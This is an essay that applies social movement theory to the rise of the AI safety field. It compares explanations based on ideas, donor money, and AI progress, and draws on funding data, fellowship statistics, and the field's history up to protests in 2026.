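# Social movement theory and the rise of AI safety

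## The growth of AI safety and the theories that could explain it

AI safety is the field of people and organizations working to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Its members include computer scientists who try to make AI systems behave as intended, policy researchers, forecasters, grant-makers and, lately, street protesters.

People disagree about what counts as AI safety. The simplest definition covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased hiring software. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that definition appealing but argue that it doesn't match how researchers and organizations in the field think and talk. Everyday usage is narrower. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, describes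 a community without formal membership whose members share certain fears, above all that AI could end humanity. The narrower sense also fits the field's history better, since the founders of the first institutes were concerned about human extinction.

### From institutes to street protest

AI safety began as a very small field. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to humanity's long-term survival. Around the same time an American nonprofit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to the dangers of superhuman AI. Scattered readers argued about those dangers on web forums such as LessWrong. Many of the same people joined effective altruism, a philanthropic and intellectual movement that seeks to do the most good with the resources available. Large donors arrived in the mid-2010s, and Open Philanthropy,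 a grant-maker close to effective altruism, soon became the main one. University centers, fellowships and policy institutes followed. The community calls this work field-building.

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had become a major donor to the field, went bankrupt in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and political attention soon followed. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside that of nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed measures toward global governance of AI. Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park that November, and the British and American governments both set up AI safety institutes. The political mood then cooled. In 2025 Britain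 renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Mass protest was the last part of the field to develop. For most of the field's history, advocates took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". As late as June 2025, *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), an essay on the activism news site Waging Nonviolence, criticized the lack of a movement holding AI to account. On October 20, 2026, activists rallied across 50 US cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people turned out at OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable, the nonprofit that organized the rallies, had launched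 only that August, and its founders came from climate activism, civil rights organizations and labor unions.

### Ideas, money or better machines

Few people dispute that sequence of events. They do dispute what drove it.

One account attributes the growth of AI safety to its arguments. Long before anyone could build a capable AI, a few philosophers and programmers worked out why a system that outperformed people might pursue goals nobody had intended, and they won over readers one at a time. In 2005 they had almost nothing besides these arguments to offer a recruit. Some later converts had a lot to lose. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most influential researchers in AI, quit Google in the month of the extinction statement because he feared where AI was heading. Frazier also points out that the community includes people who build AI systems for a living and stand to lose from heavy regulation.

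The other account starts with the donors. Shazeda Ahmed studied the field with colleagues at Princeton. Ahmed (2023), *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, describes a possible route into it, in which a student reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds a forum full of people discussing it, gets career advice from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours and ends up working on AI at a company such as OpenAI. Prize competitions, some at academic computer science conferences, offered as much as $1 million. Ahmed worries that ideas with this much backing will crowd out other views of what is wrong with AI.

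Ahmed's evidence is better at showing where the money went than what it caused. She and her colleagues started with what donors were funding and then described the results, so they were unlikely to notice anything that grew without grants. Their academic paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, is more even-handed than an explanation based on money alone. It calls the ideas of effective altruism and the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) foundational, and says that "large infusions of capital" spread them. It is also hard to choose between ideas and money as explanations because someone had to persuade the donors, so a grant from a person convinced by *Superintelligence* is evidence for both.

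A third explanation, which doesn't depend on brilliant arguments or rich patrons, is that AI got much better. Warnings about superhuman machines sounded like science fiction in 2005, but less so once anyone with a browser could talk to ChatGPT. November 2022 provides a rough test, because the field lost one of its richest donors in the same month that ChatGPT was released, and its influence still grew. This counts against a simple version of the funding explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Other donors kept giving, and earlier grants had already paid for the institutes and trained staff that officials turned to for advice. Progress in AI also does not explain why so many officials chose this community over the researchers who had spent years warning about discrimination and surveillance.

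### Why grievance is not enough

Sociologists had a similar argument about protest movements half a century ago, starting with how to define a movement. *The concept of social movement* (Diani, 1992) compared the leading theorists' definitions and found that they largely agreed: a social movement is a network of people and groups who share an identity and act together in a conflict over social change. This definition excludes interest groups and single protests.

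John McCarthy and Mayer Zald used a much less demanding definition, under which a movement is a set of opinions in a population that favor some social change. They called a formal organization that pursues the movement's goals a social movement organization. AI safety met their definition of a movement as soon as a number of people wanted AI development to go differently. Diani's definition also requires an opponent, and the AI safety community did not obviously have one, since its members were taking jobs at the AI companies.

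Until the 1970s most American sociologists explained movements by people's grievances. Hardship produced discontent, the discontented came to share a belief about its cause, and then they acted. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted this. Several studies had found little or no relationship between how deprived people were and whether they joined in collective action. McCarthy and Zald also pointed to Medicare, the US health insurance program for the elderly. Groups of senior citizens lobbied for it, but they formed only after the legislation had reached Congress, and a lobbying organization created by the AFL-CIO union federation organized them. The elderly had needed money for medical care all along, but that need had not produced an organization.

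McCarthy and Zald therefore proposed assuming that there is "always enough discontent in any society" to support a movement if it is well organized and backed by some established elite. They were quoting Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, who thought the assumption extreme.

Later evidence suggests it was a reasonable bet. Between 2006 and 2011, Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet studied 20 American communities where a sociologist would expect opposition, because each faced a proposal for a large energy project with official warnings of environmental risk. McAdam reports in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* that only one community produced an opposition movement, which was tame and short-lived, and that 24 of the study's 28 protests took place there. In almost a third of the communities, residents came to welcome the project for its jobs.

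McAdam also describes an experiment by William Gamson and colleagues, in which an increasingly coercive organizer pressed 33 groups of volunteers to make video statements that would help an oil company in a legal case. The injustice was plain to everyone by the end, but slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted.

These results bear on the third explanation of AI safety's growth, a grievance theory in which people organize against a danger as it becomes more visible. Visible danger may well be necessary, but on McAdam's evidence people usually don't organize in response to it. Energy projects are an imperfect comparison, since each threatens one identifiable town while advanced AI threatens everybody to some uncertain degree. That difference should make organizing against AI harder, which would leave more of the movement's growth to be explained by other factors.

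### Four candidates

**Resource mobilization** is the theory that, because grievances are common, a movement's growth depends on whether it can gather money, people, skills and legitimacy. McCarthy and Zald started from the economist Mancur Olson's question of why any one person would contribute to a movement if everyone benefits when it succeeds. Part of their answer is the conscience constituent, a supporter who gives resources without standing to gain personally from the movement's success. The term doesn't quite fit AI safety's donors, because a donor who helps to prevent human extinction gains as much as anyone. But critics of the field describe something close to the theory's general picture, in which outside money builds organizations that then find their members.

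**Framing** means defining a problem, its cause, its remedy and the reason to act. Sociologists who study it start from the premise that people give events their meaning. A chatbot that threatens a user could be described as a joke, a faulty product or an early sign of something much worse, and people's responses will depend on which description they accept. Benford (1997), in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, credits this approach with returning ideas and interpretation to a field that had come to focus mostly on organizations and incentives. Of the four theories, framing is the most compatible with the view that AI safety grew by persuasion, though a persuasive frame can still be wrong.

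**Political opportunity** means the features of a political system that make collective action easier or more likely to succeed. McAdam lists four: how open the system is, how stable its elite alliances are, whether a movement has elite allies, and how able and willing the state is to repress it. *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* (Goodwin and Jasper, 1999) quotes a strong version of the theory from Sidney Tarrow, who holds that even groups with mild grievances and few resources may mobilize when an opportunity appears, while groups with deeper grievances and more resources may not if they lack an opportunity. Applying the theory to AI safety would shift attention from the field itself to the governments that began asking for advice in 2023.

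The fourth theory comes from the study of international relations and concerns **epistemic communities**, which are networks of recognized experts who advise policymakers and share values, causal beliefs and standards of proof. The political scientist Peter Haas set out the idea in *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special journal issue. He argued that when officials are uncertain about a complex technical problem, they turn to specialists, and the way the specialists present the problem can shape what those officials take their country's interests to be.

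Scholars have already applied this theory to AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treated AI researchers as an epistemic community well before ChatGPT, and listed access to top decision-makers and early influence over the terms of debate among their advantages. Ahmed and colleagues apply the term to AI safety specifically, but define it more loosely, as a community with its own values and methods of producing knowledge. A group can meet that definition even if no official regards its members as experts. Haas's version is stricter, and only his leads to a prediction about policy.

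The predictions below extend general claims by McCarthy, Zald, Tarrow and Haas to AI safety, which they were not writing about. The last row adds progress in AI for comparison.

| Explanation | What is scarce | What should come first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource mobilization | Money, staff, skills, legitimacy | Grants and organizations, then recruits and influence | Growth without new resources, or rich organizations that attract nobody |
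| Framing | A description of the risk that outsiders find convincing | A new message, then new supporters | An old message that suddenly works although nobody has changed it |
| Political opportunity | Access to power and allies within the elite | A shift in government or among elites, then mobilization | Growth while institutions stay closed, or openings that nobody uses |
| Epistemic communities | Expertise that officials recognize | Agreement among experts and uncertainty among officials, then requests for advice | Officials who follow a divided profession, or who ignore a united one when they are unsure what to do |
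| Progress in AI | Visible evidence of what AI can do | A jump in capabilities, then alarm | Growth in years without such a jump, or jumps that recruit few people |

### Why the test is hard

The theories were developed from other cases. Goodwin and Jasper complain that scholars of political opportunity mostly tested their ideas on the labor and civil rights movements, in which excluded people demanded rights from a state that might well repress them. AI safety's early members were mostly educated professionals who faced no repression. McCarthy and Zald admit to relying on American cases and on organizations of the left. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) finds that most research on epistemic communities has looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time. AI safety also includes philosophers, donors and bloggers, and it is not clear in advance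 whose agreement should count. *Making AI Inevitable* notes that Guterres presented the extinction statement as the common view of experts when the AI community was deeply divided.

The theories also overlap. A billionaire who funds a policy institute is both a source of resources and an elite ally. If the institute's staff then brief a minister, they are both acting as experts and framing the problem. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical account of the field, lists "overlapping funding networks" among the things that bind AI safety into an epistemic community, so funding, the main cause in one theory, is part of the definition in another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that ideas, organizational resources and political opportunities work jointly. That is probably true of most movements, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of the three was lacking at a given moment,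 and so which one made the difference when it arrived.

The most serious problem is hindsight. Benford, who helped to develop the framing approach, accuses his colleagues of starting from a successful mobilization, working back to what its activists had said, and crediting the success to that message. They seldom study framings that failed. Political opportunity has a similar problem. William Gamson and David Meyer warned that the concept was turning into a "sponge" that soaks up everything around a movement, and Goodwin and Jasper found that a study of the US peace movement of the 1980s counted President Reagan's policies as opportunities, even though activists were protesting against those policies. A theory this flexible can explain the growth of AI safety, but it could have explained equally well why the field remained a handful of people on a forum, if that had happened instead.

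McAdam's remedy is to compare places where a movement could have formed, including the many where none did. A single field doesn't allow a proper comparison of this kind, but its history includes partial substitutes, moments when one ingredient was present and another was missing. The warning about extinction circulated for years before heads of government repeated it. FTX's money disappeared just as public interest began to rise quickly. The history also includes outright failures, such as the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium on AI development, which in Frazier's judgment drew headlines but did nothing to slow the technology.

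## Open Philanthropy and the money behind the field

Resource mobilization is the easiest of these theories to check, because most of AI safety's large donors publish their grants. The theory is about more than movements' need for money.

McCarthy and Zald distinguish a movement's adherents, who believe in its goals, from its constituents, who give it money, time or facilities. Believing takes little effort, so an organization has to work to turn adherents into constituents and to keep them. White Northern liberals who supported the Southern civil rights movement were conscience constituents, meaning supporters who did not stand to benefit directly from its success. McCarthy and Zald add that a few supporters may not share the movement's values.

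They also distinguish a movement from its "industry", meaning all the organizations that pursue its broad goals. The number of organizations can grow while the number of believers stays the same, if somebody pays the staff. In a 1973 paper they had already described professional movement organizations, which have full-time leaders, get most of their money from outside the group they speak for, and have few real members. *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, an annotated reading list for a sociology course, points out that they also asked in that paper whether the interests of people with money would shape movements.

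McCarthy and Zald's boldest claim is that organizers may define, create and manipulate grievances. Applied to AI safety, this would make fear of AI partly a product of the organizations that donors fund. It wouldn't make the fear mistaken, because organizers can also promote real grievances, such as the medical bills of the elderly people who lobbied for Medicare.

### Five kinds of resource

Money is only one of the resources a movement can use. Bob Edwards and John McCarthy later listed five types, illustrated here with this reference's own examples from AI safety. Material resources are money and equipment. Human resources are labor and skill, such as a machine learning researcher's time. Social-organizational resources are networks and institutions, such as the LessWrong forum. Cultural resources are shared knowledge, such as a literature that newcomers can read. Moral resources are legitimacy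 and the endorsement of respected people.

Edwards and McCarthy also describe four ways to get resources. A movement can produce them itself, collect them from many small givers, borrow them from existing institutions or receive them from a patron. AI safety has relied on patrons for money, but its early members produced their own literature, and its research centers borrowed the standing of Oxford and Berkeley.

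The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society distinguishes two versions of resource mobilization theory. In one, outside elite sponsors supply money, organization and leadership, while in the other a movement's own grassroots supply what it needs. AI safety's funding since 2015 has been much closer to the elite version.

### Who paid

For about a decade the field relied on modest private gifts. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's scholarly history of the donors, names the investor Peter Thiel as the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

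In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later became the field's most important donor, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how he changed his mind. At the time of the refusal, Karnofsky already agreed with MIRI that an AI with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's existence. But he knew little about AI research, so he looked at what better-informed people thought, and few of them endorsed the institute.

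By 2015 Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff had talked informally with researchers and investors worried about catastrophic risks. Karnofsky credited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute with changing his view of who counted as an expert. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

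Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. These totals, and the figures below unless another source is named, come from a dataset of 323 events in the field's history that was posted on LessWrong in July 2026. A single grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, made up 69% of the 2017 total. Without it, Open Philanthropy would have spent $13.2 million that year, still twice as much as in 2016.

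Whether the OpenAI grant counts as AI safety funding is debatable. Campos and Schiff report that some people in the community think it helped OpenAI speed up the technology they fear. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy a say in OpenAI's approach to safety.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post last updated in January 2025, ranks this fund second, after Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November. The *Overview* estimates that the Future Fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million by August 2022, including $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant built by the organization Ought. After FTX's bankruptcy, many recipients of later grants had to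 return the money.

Tallinn's fund soon made up for much of that loss. Its giving rose from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, an increase equal to about three quarters of what FTX had paid out.

Governments began funding AI safety on a large scale in 2023, mostly through new national institutes. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reorganized its work into 13 funds open to several donors.

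### How far to trust the totals

The dataset lists $763.6 million in grants. Field-building accounts for $326.1 million of this, or 43%, but that share overstates the movement's investment in its own capacity because it includes Britain's AI taskforce, a government body that started with £100 million, or about $125 million at the dataset's exchange rate. Excluding the taskforce from both figures lowers the share to about 31%.

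Governments accounted for about $339 million of the total, or 44%. Some of that amount comes from program budgets that officials had announced but not necessarily spent, so it is not strictly comparable with a foundation's grants.

Other counts give quite different figures for the main donors:

| Donor | Dataset | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $177 million in itemized grants, or $305 million in annual totals | $330 million by 2023 (Campos and Schiff); $336 million by January 2025 (*Overview*) |
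| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $109 million for 2020–2024 | $53 million from 2019 to January 2025 (*Overview*) |
| FTX Future Fund | $18.7 million in named grants | About $32 million (*Overview*) |

The itemized figure for Open Philanthropy is low because the list has only 79 entries for all donors together. The *Overview* puts Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant at $1.67 million, which implies that Open Philanthropy alone made about 200 grants. The dataset's figure for Tallinn's fund is probably too high, since it uses the fund's overall yearly totals, while the *Overview* counts only AI safety projects.

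The itemized list omits a cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021, worth $665 million, or nearly as much as all the listed grants combined. The *Overview* mentions the gift but leaves it off its chart of the field's funding. Whether it belongs there depends on how much of it the institute has spent on AI.

Older estimates don't help much either. The *Overview* cites a figure of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017, which is less than Open Philanthropy alone gave that year, even excluding the OpenAI grant. The counts all show that Open Philanthropy was the largest private grant-maker and that large sums arrived only after 2015, but they are much less reliable for comparing individual research areas.

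### Did the money come first?

MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong all had committed members before Open Philanthropy made a large grant for AI, and Bostrom had already published *Superintelligence*. If money drove the growth of AI safety, grants should generally have come before recruits and research, but at the very beginning they did not. McCarthy and Zald could accept this, since they assume that some discontent already exists.

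AI governance, the study of how to regulate and direct the technology, fits their expectation well. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT made AI an urgent topic for most politicians, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. According to the dataset, governance "exploded" after ChatGPT, with annual funding rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The growth looks less sudden if the figures include the Georgetown grant, whose five-year total was three times the 2023 amount.

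Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, looks like a counterexample. The dataset lists only about $1 million in grants for it, yet the number of papers rose from roughly 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. That is about 37 times as much research as would be expected from the grants, given the field's average ratio of papers to dollars.

The factor of 37 shouldn't be taken too seriously. The *Overview* lists a single interpretability grant, $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy to the research group EleutherAI in 2023, and adding it would cut the factor to roughly ten. AI companies also pay for safety research from their own budgets, so the researchers had resources that don't appear in a list of grants. The *Overview* estimates that four of these companies were spending around $32 million a year in total, and it singles out Anthropic's contribution to interpretability.

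Spending and research also moved in opposite directions for the field as a whole. Open Philanthropy's annual spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and fell to about $46 million in 2023. Over the same two years, the number of AI safety papers rose from 351 to 890, and it reached 3,813 by 2025.

This could be a delay, since a grant made in 2021 might support a doctoral student who publishes in 2025. Open Philanthropy also makes large grants that cover several years, such as $11 million over five years to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the *Overview* counts each one in the year it was awarded. But ChatGPT came out in the middle of this period and drew many more researchers to the subject, and annual totals can't separate its effect from the delayed effect of earlier grants.

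### What people in the field said

Interviews give more direct evidence of people's reasons. Taillandier and colleagues drew on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and transhumanism, a movement to transform the human condition through technology. They added 15 interviews on AI safety for the paper.

One computer science graduate student at first rejected the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with the value of future people's lives. A computer science professor said that a better person might spend more time on AI safety, but that he stayed out because he would lose his funding and couldn't support as many students.

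These accounts are limited evidence against the idea that donors simply bought researchers. Someone who joined for the salary might not tell an interviewer so, and most of the interviews took place before the field had much public attention.

Other interviews suggest that effective altruism's leaders set its direction. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described "a little bit of a disconnect" between the leaders, who had become more interested in existential risks, and the rest of the community. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that struggles between competing moral and economic expectations best explain the movement's change of priorities, and they reject the view that the change followed logically from its philosophy. Donors had to choose among causes that all had sincere advocates, and AI safety's advocates gained a great deal from that choice.

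### Patrons who select and patrons who build

Donors can shape a movement without changing anyone's opinions. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) studied elite funding of the Black movement in the United States. *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization* summarizes their finding that the money went mostly to moderates and did not fund a revolution. Sociologists call this effect channelling. The moderate groups a patron supports can hire staff and keep going while radical groups struggle, even if the patron never asks the radicals to calm down.

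Tim Bartley (2007), whom Taillandier and colleagues cite, gives foundations a more creative role. His paper *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* is about forest certification, which labels wood from responsibly managed forests. Bartley argues that foundations helped build the entire field of organizations around certification.

Bartley's account fits AI safety better until about 2023. Channelling requires a radical wing for patrons to pass over, and AI safety barely had one. Its donors' problem was that there was very little to fund. According to Campos and Schiff, they often had to judge applicants without degrees in the subject, established university programs or a record of success to go by. They responded by paying for online courses, research forums and training programs.

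Donors were still creating organizations years later. In late 2025, a grant-maker that appears to be Coefficient Giving advertised in *help us find founders for new ai safety projects* for recruiters to headhunt people who could start new projects, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. This reverses the pattern McCarthy and Zald wrote about, in which organizers look for money.

Protest groups now make it possible to test channelling as well. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, writes that grassroots organizations have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, as channelling predicts. But Gates is not a neutral source, having founded the grassroots group Humans in Control in January 2026, and the post is an appeal for support.

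Protesters might also be short of money for other reasons. Many of their groups are less than a year old. Some are 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which can lobby freely under US law but generally can't offer donors a tax deduction. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) describes a worry that funders who support partisan groups will alienate the other party, though it argues that the worry is misplaced.

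Campos and Schiff suggest a less innocent reason for the shortage of money for protest. Donors and AI company leaders move in the same social circles, which may limit the ability of the field's main organizations to fund work the companies would see as hostile. This explanation is closest to Jenkins and Eckert's, but the shortage alone doesn't establish it. Better evidence would be a record of how donors decided on comparable applications from protest groups and research institutes.

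The $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute does not fit the channelling account well. Two years after receiving it, the institute published the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, a far more confrontational demand than most of the field had been making. The donor could not have foreseen this in 2021, but it shows that not all of the field's rich patrons ended up supporting quiet research.

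### Money from the AI companies

Much of the field's future funding may come from shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the nonprofit Redwood Research was operating on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan also reported that a further $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings.

Anthropic has since gone public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay that the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The pledge does not commit them to funding AI safety, but 1% of $40 billion is $400 million a year, more than the dataset itemizes for the whole period from the start of 2024 to mid-2026.

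These sums would tie the field's income to the success of the companies it is trying to make safer. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are already heavily exposed to AI, and asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. A commenter thought it might not matter much, because funding would also be worth much less then.

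If donors' fortunes rise with AI's capabilities, large grants and alarming new models will tend to arrive together. It will then be even harder to tell whether the money or the models attracted the field's next recruits.

### How few people had to be persuaded

The theory contributes to the ideas-versus-money dispute mainly by focusing on whom the arguments had to persuade. A movement that depends on small donations has to convince thousands of people before it can hire anyone. AI safety could pay for institutes and fellowships after convincing a handful, including Karnofsky, Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn. The field's size in 2020 is therefore poor evidence that its arguments were excellent, though they may have been. A weak argument that appealed to the same few people could have brought in enough money for just as many jobs.

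Karnofsky said no in 2011 and yes a few years later, and money doesn't explain the change. He had already accepted much of MIRI's case when he said no. Between the two decisions, a respected university press published Bostrom's book and prominent scientists signed the open letter. Edwards and McCarthy would call this kind of credibility a moral resource, so their theory could explain why he changed his mind as well as what he did with the money.

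That broader version of the theory is hard to refute, because if credibility is a resource, every successful argument is also a successful mobilization of resources, and the dispute is settled by definition. A version limited to money is easier to refute and more useful. It explains the number of organizations after 2015 well, but it explains little about the people who were already working on the problem when the donors arrived.

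## Careers, fellowships and the cost of joining

People who took up AI safety before donors began funding it had little to gain from it, while many later recruits could expect a salary. Sociologists who ask why people join movements have mostly studied cases where joining is expensive or dangerous. The classic case is Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi.

### The no-shows of Freedom Summer

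In 1964 the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights organization, led a campaign that took more than 1,000 volunteers to Mississippi to register voters and teach in improvised schools. Most were white students from Northern colleges. Within ten days, according to a Publishers Weekly review of *Freedom Summer*, McAdam's book on the project, local segregationists had murdered three participants. Dozens more later suffered beatings and arrests.

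Volunteers had to apply before the summer. In a 1986 article, McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who applied but never showed up. The no-shows make the study valuable because interviews with activists alone can't establish what set them apart. People who stayed at home might have held the same opinions and had just as many activist friends. And because the applications were written beforehand, applicants couldn't adjust their answers to fit what they did later.

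McAdam distinguished the cost of activism from its risk. Cost is the time, money and energy an activity takes. Risk is the physical, legal, social or financial danger a person expects from it. Signing a petition costs almost nothing, but it could be very risky for an American in the early 1950s. Freedom Summer was high in both cost and risk.

Doug McAdam used the term "biographical availability" to mean freedom from personal commitments that make taking part harder, such as a full-time job, a marriage or children. A single student on summer vacation could leave for Mississippi to join Freedom Summer more easily than a parent with a job.

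In McAdam's model, strong belief makes people willing to act, and past activism and ties to other activists help them go through with it. The applications largely supported the model. Participants belonged to more organizations than the no-shows, had done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. Availability was not among the main differences.

Availability may still have determined who applied, since most applicants were students who had already decided they could spare the summer. A comparison among applicants would miss that effect.

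Later research has done little to support the idea of biographical availability. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (2006) examined a campaign by Nicaragua Exchange, an American solidarity group of the 1980s. It confirmed that personal ties matter but raised doubts about availability and about whether belonging to organizations has an independent effect. In *Freedom summer abroad*, Eddy (2010) found four main paths into international human rights work, through nonviolent activism, peace churches, anarchism and solidarity movements. Eddy argues that earlier scholars paid too little attention to transformative events and changes of attitude. This account leaves more room for the influence of ideas than McAdam's comparison does, because his applicants already agreed with the cause.

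### From student group to salary

The usual path into AI safety looks like the start of a professional career. It can begin in a university student group, and it usually includes an introductory course and a research fellowship, as well as the forum and the advice from 80,000 Hours that Ahmed described. Recruits face little danger and are paid from the fellowship onward.

The best-documented fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. For summer 2027, it is offering a stipend of $19,200 for about 12 weeks, or roughly $1,600 a week. It also covers housing, food and travel, and provides $24,000 worth of computing.

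Getting in is hard. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS has become much more selective since Ryan Kidd, who works there, put its acceptance rate at about 15%. It is less clear how fast demand grew. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a roughly 20-fold rise in applications over three years, but the table in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows completed applications not quite doubling over the latest five cohorts, from 1,184 to 2,210. Both could be right if most of the growth came early, from a very small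 base, or if the 20-fold figure includes unfinished applications.

MATS may also be unusual. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* includes a rough guess that acceptance rates across AI safety programs stayed about the same for two years, because the programs added places as interest grew. One of them, Pivotal, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

Most people who finish MATS stay in the field. According to the program's website, 75% of pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, an earlier announcement, put the share at about 80% of 446 fellows and reported that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. MATS also says that about 80% of fellows who apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months get one.

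These figures don't show how many fellows would have ended up in AI safety anyway. McAdam later used a better design to study Teach For America, which places young graduates in struggling schools. Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach For America* describes how he compared people who finished the program with people who dropped out and people who turned down an offer. MATS could make a similar comparison using the 63 applicants on its 2026 waiting list, who came close to getting in.

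### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best available count, puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). About 600 do technical research and 500 work on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. The same author's total for 2022 was 400.

The author looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive estimate. It is probably too high in some places and too low in others. The list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are better known for work on AI's present-day harms than on loss of control. The combined figure for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic is only 105 people, and a commenter thought DeepMind's technical safety team alone was larger than the figure listed for DeepMind.

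Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's figure as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, but criticizes the count for not defining safety work. Using 373 instead of 105 would raise the estimated size of the field to nearly 1,400 people.

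Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* checked a higher estimate, that 2,000 to 3,500 people do AI safety research full-time, and found that the cited article only partly supported it. The article's figure was a "few thousand" people working on several kinds of major AI risk.

A few training programs strongly influence who is in the field, whichever total is right. If 80% of MATS's 446 alumni stayed, that is about 360 people, or a third of the 2025 count.

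### Four ways to take part

A safety job at an AI company has very little cost, in McAdam's sense, for the researcher who takes it. Transformer notes that the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. But the company's safety researchers do give up independence. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

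Independent researchers who live on grants have more freedom but less security. Kidd says the usual alternative to a fellowship is to apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. In Kidd's view, many of the people MATS rejected were very capable but had no better option. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that fellows named their publication record and funding as the biggest obstacles that remained after the program.

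Volunteer protesters get no salary or career path. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (October 2026) reports that Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester, put her degree on hold and set aside her ambition to become a professor after becoming convinced that AI could wipe out humanity. She now writes about AI safety and volunteers for PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of artificial general intelligence until there is effective regulation. She has handed out leaflets, given talks and helped organize an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

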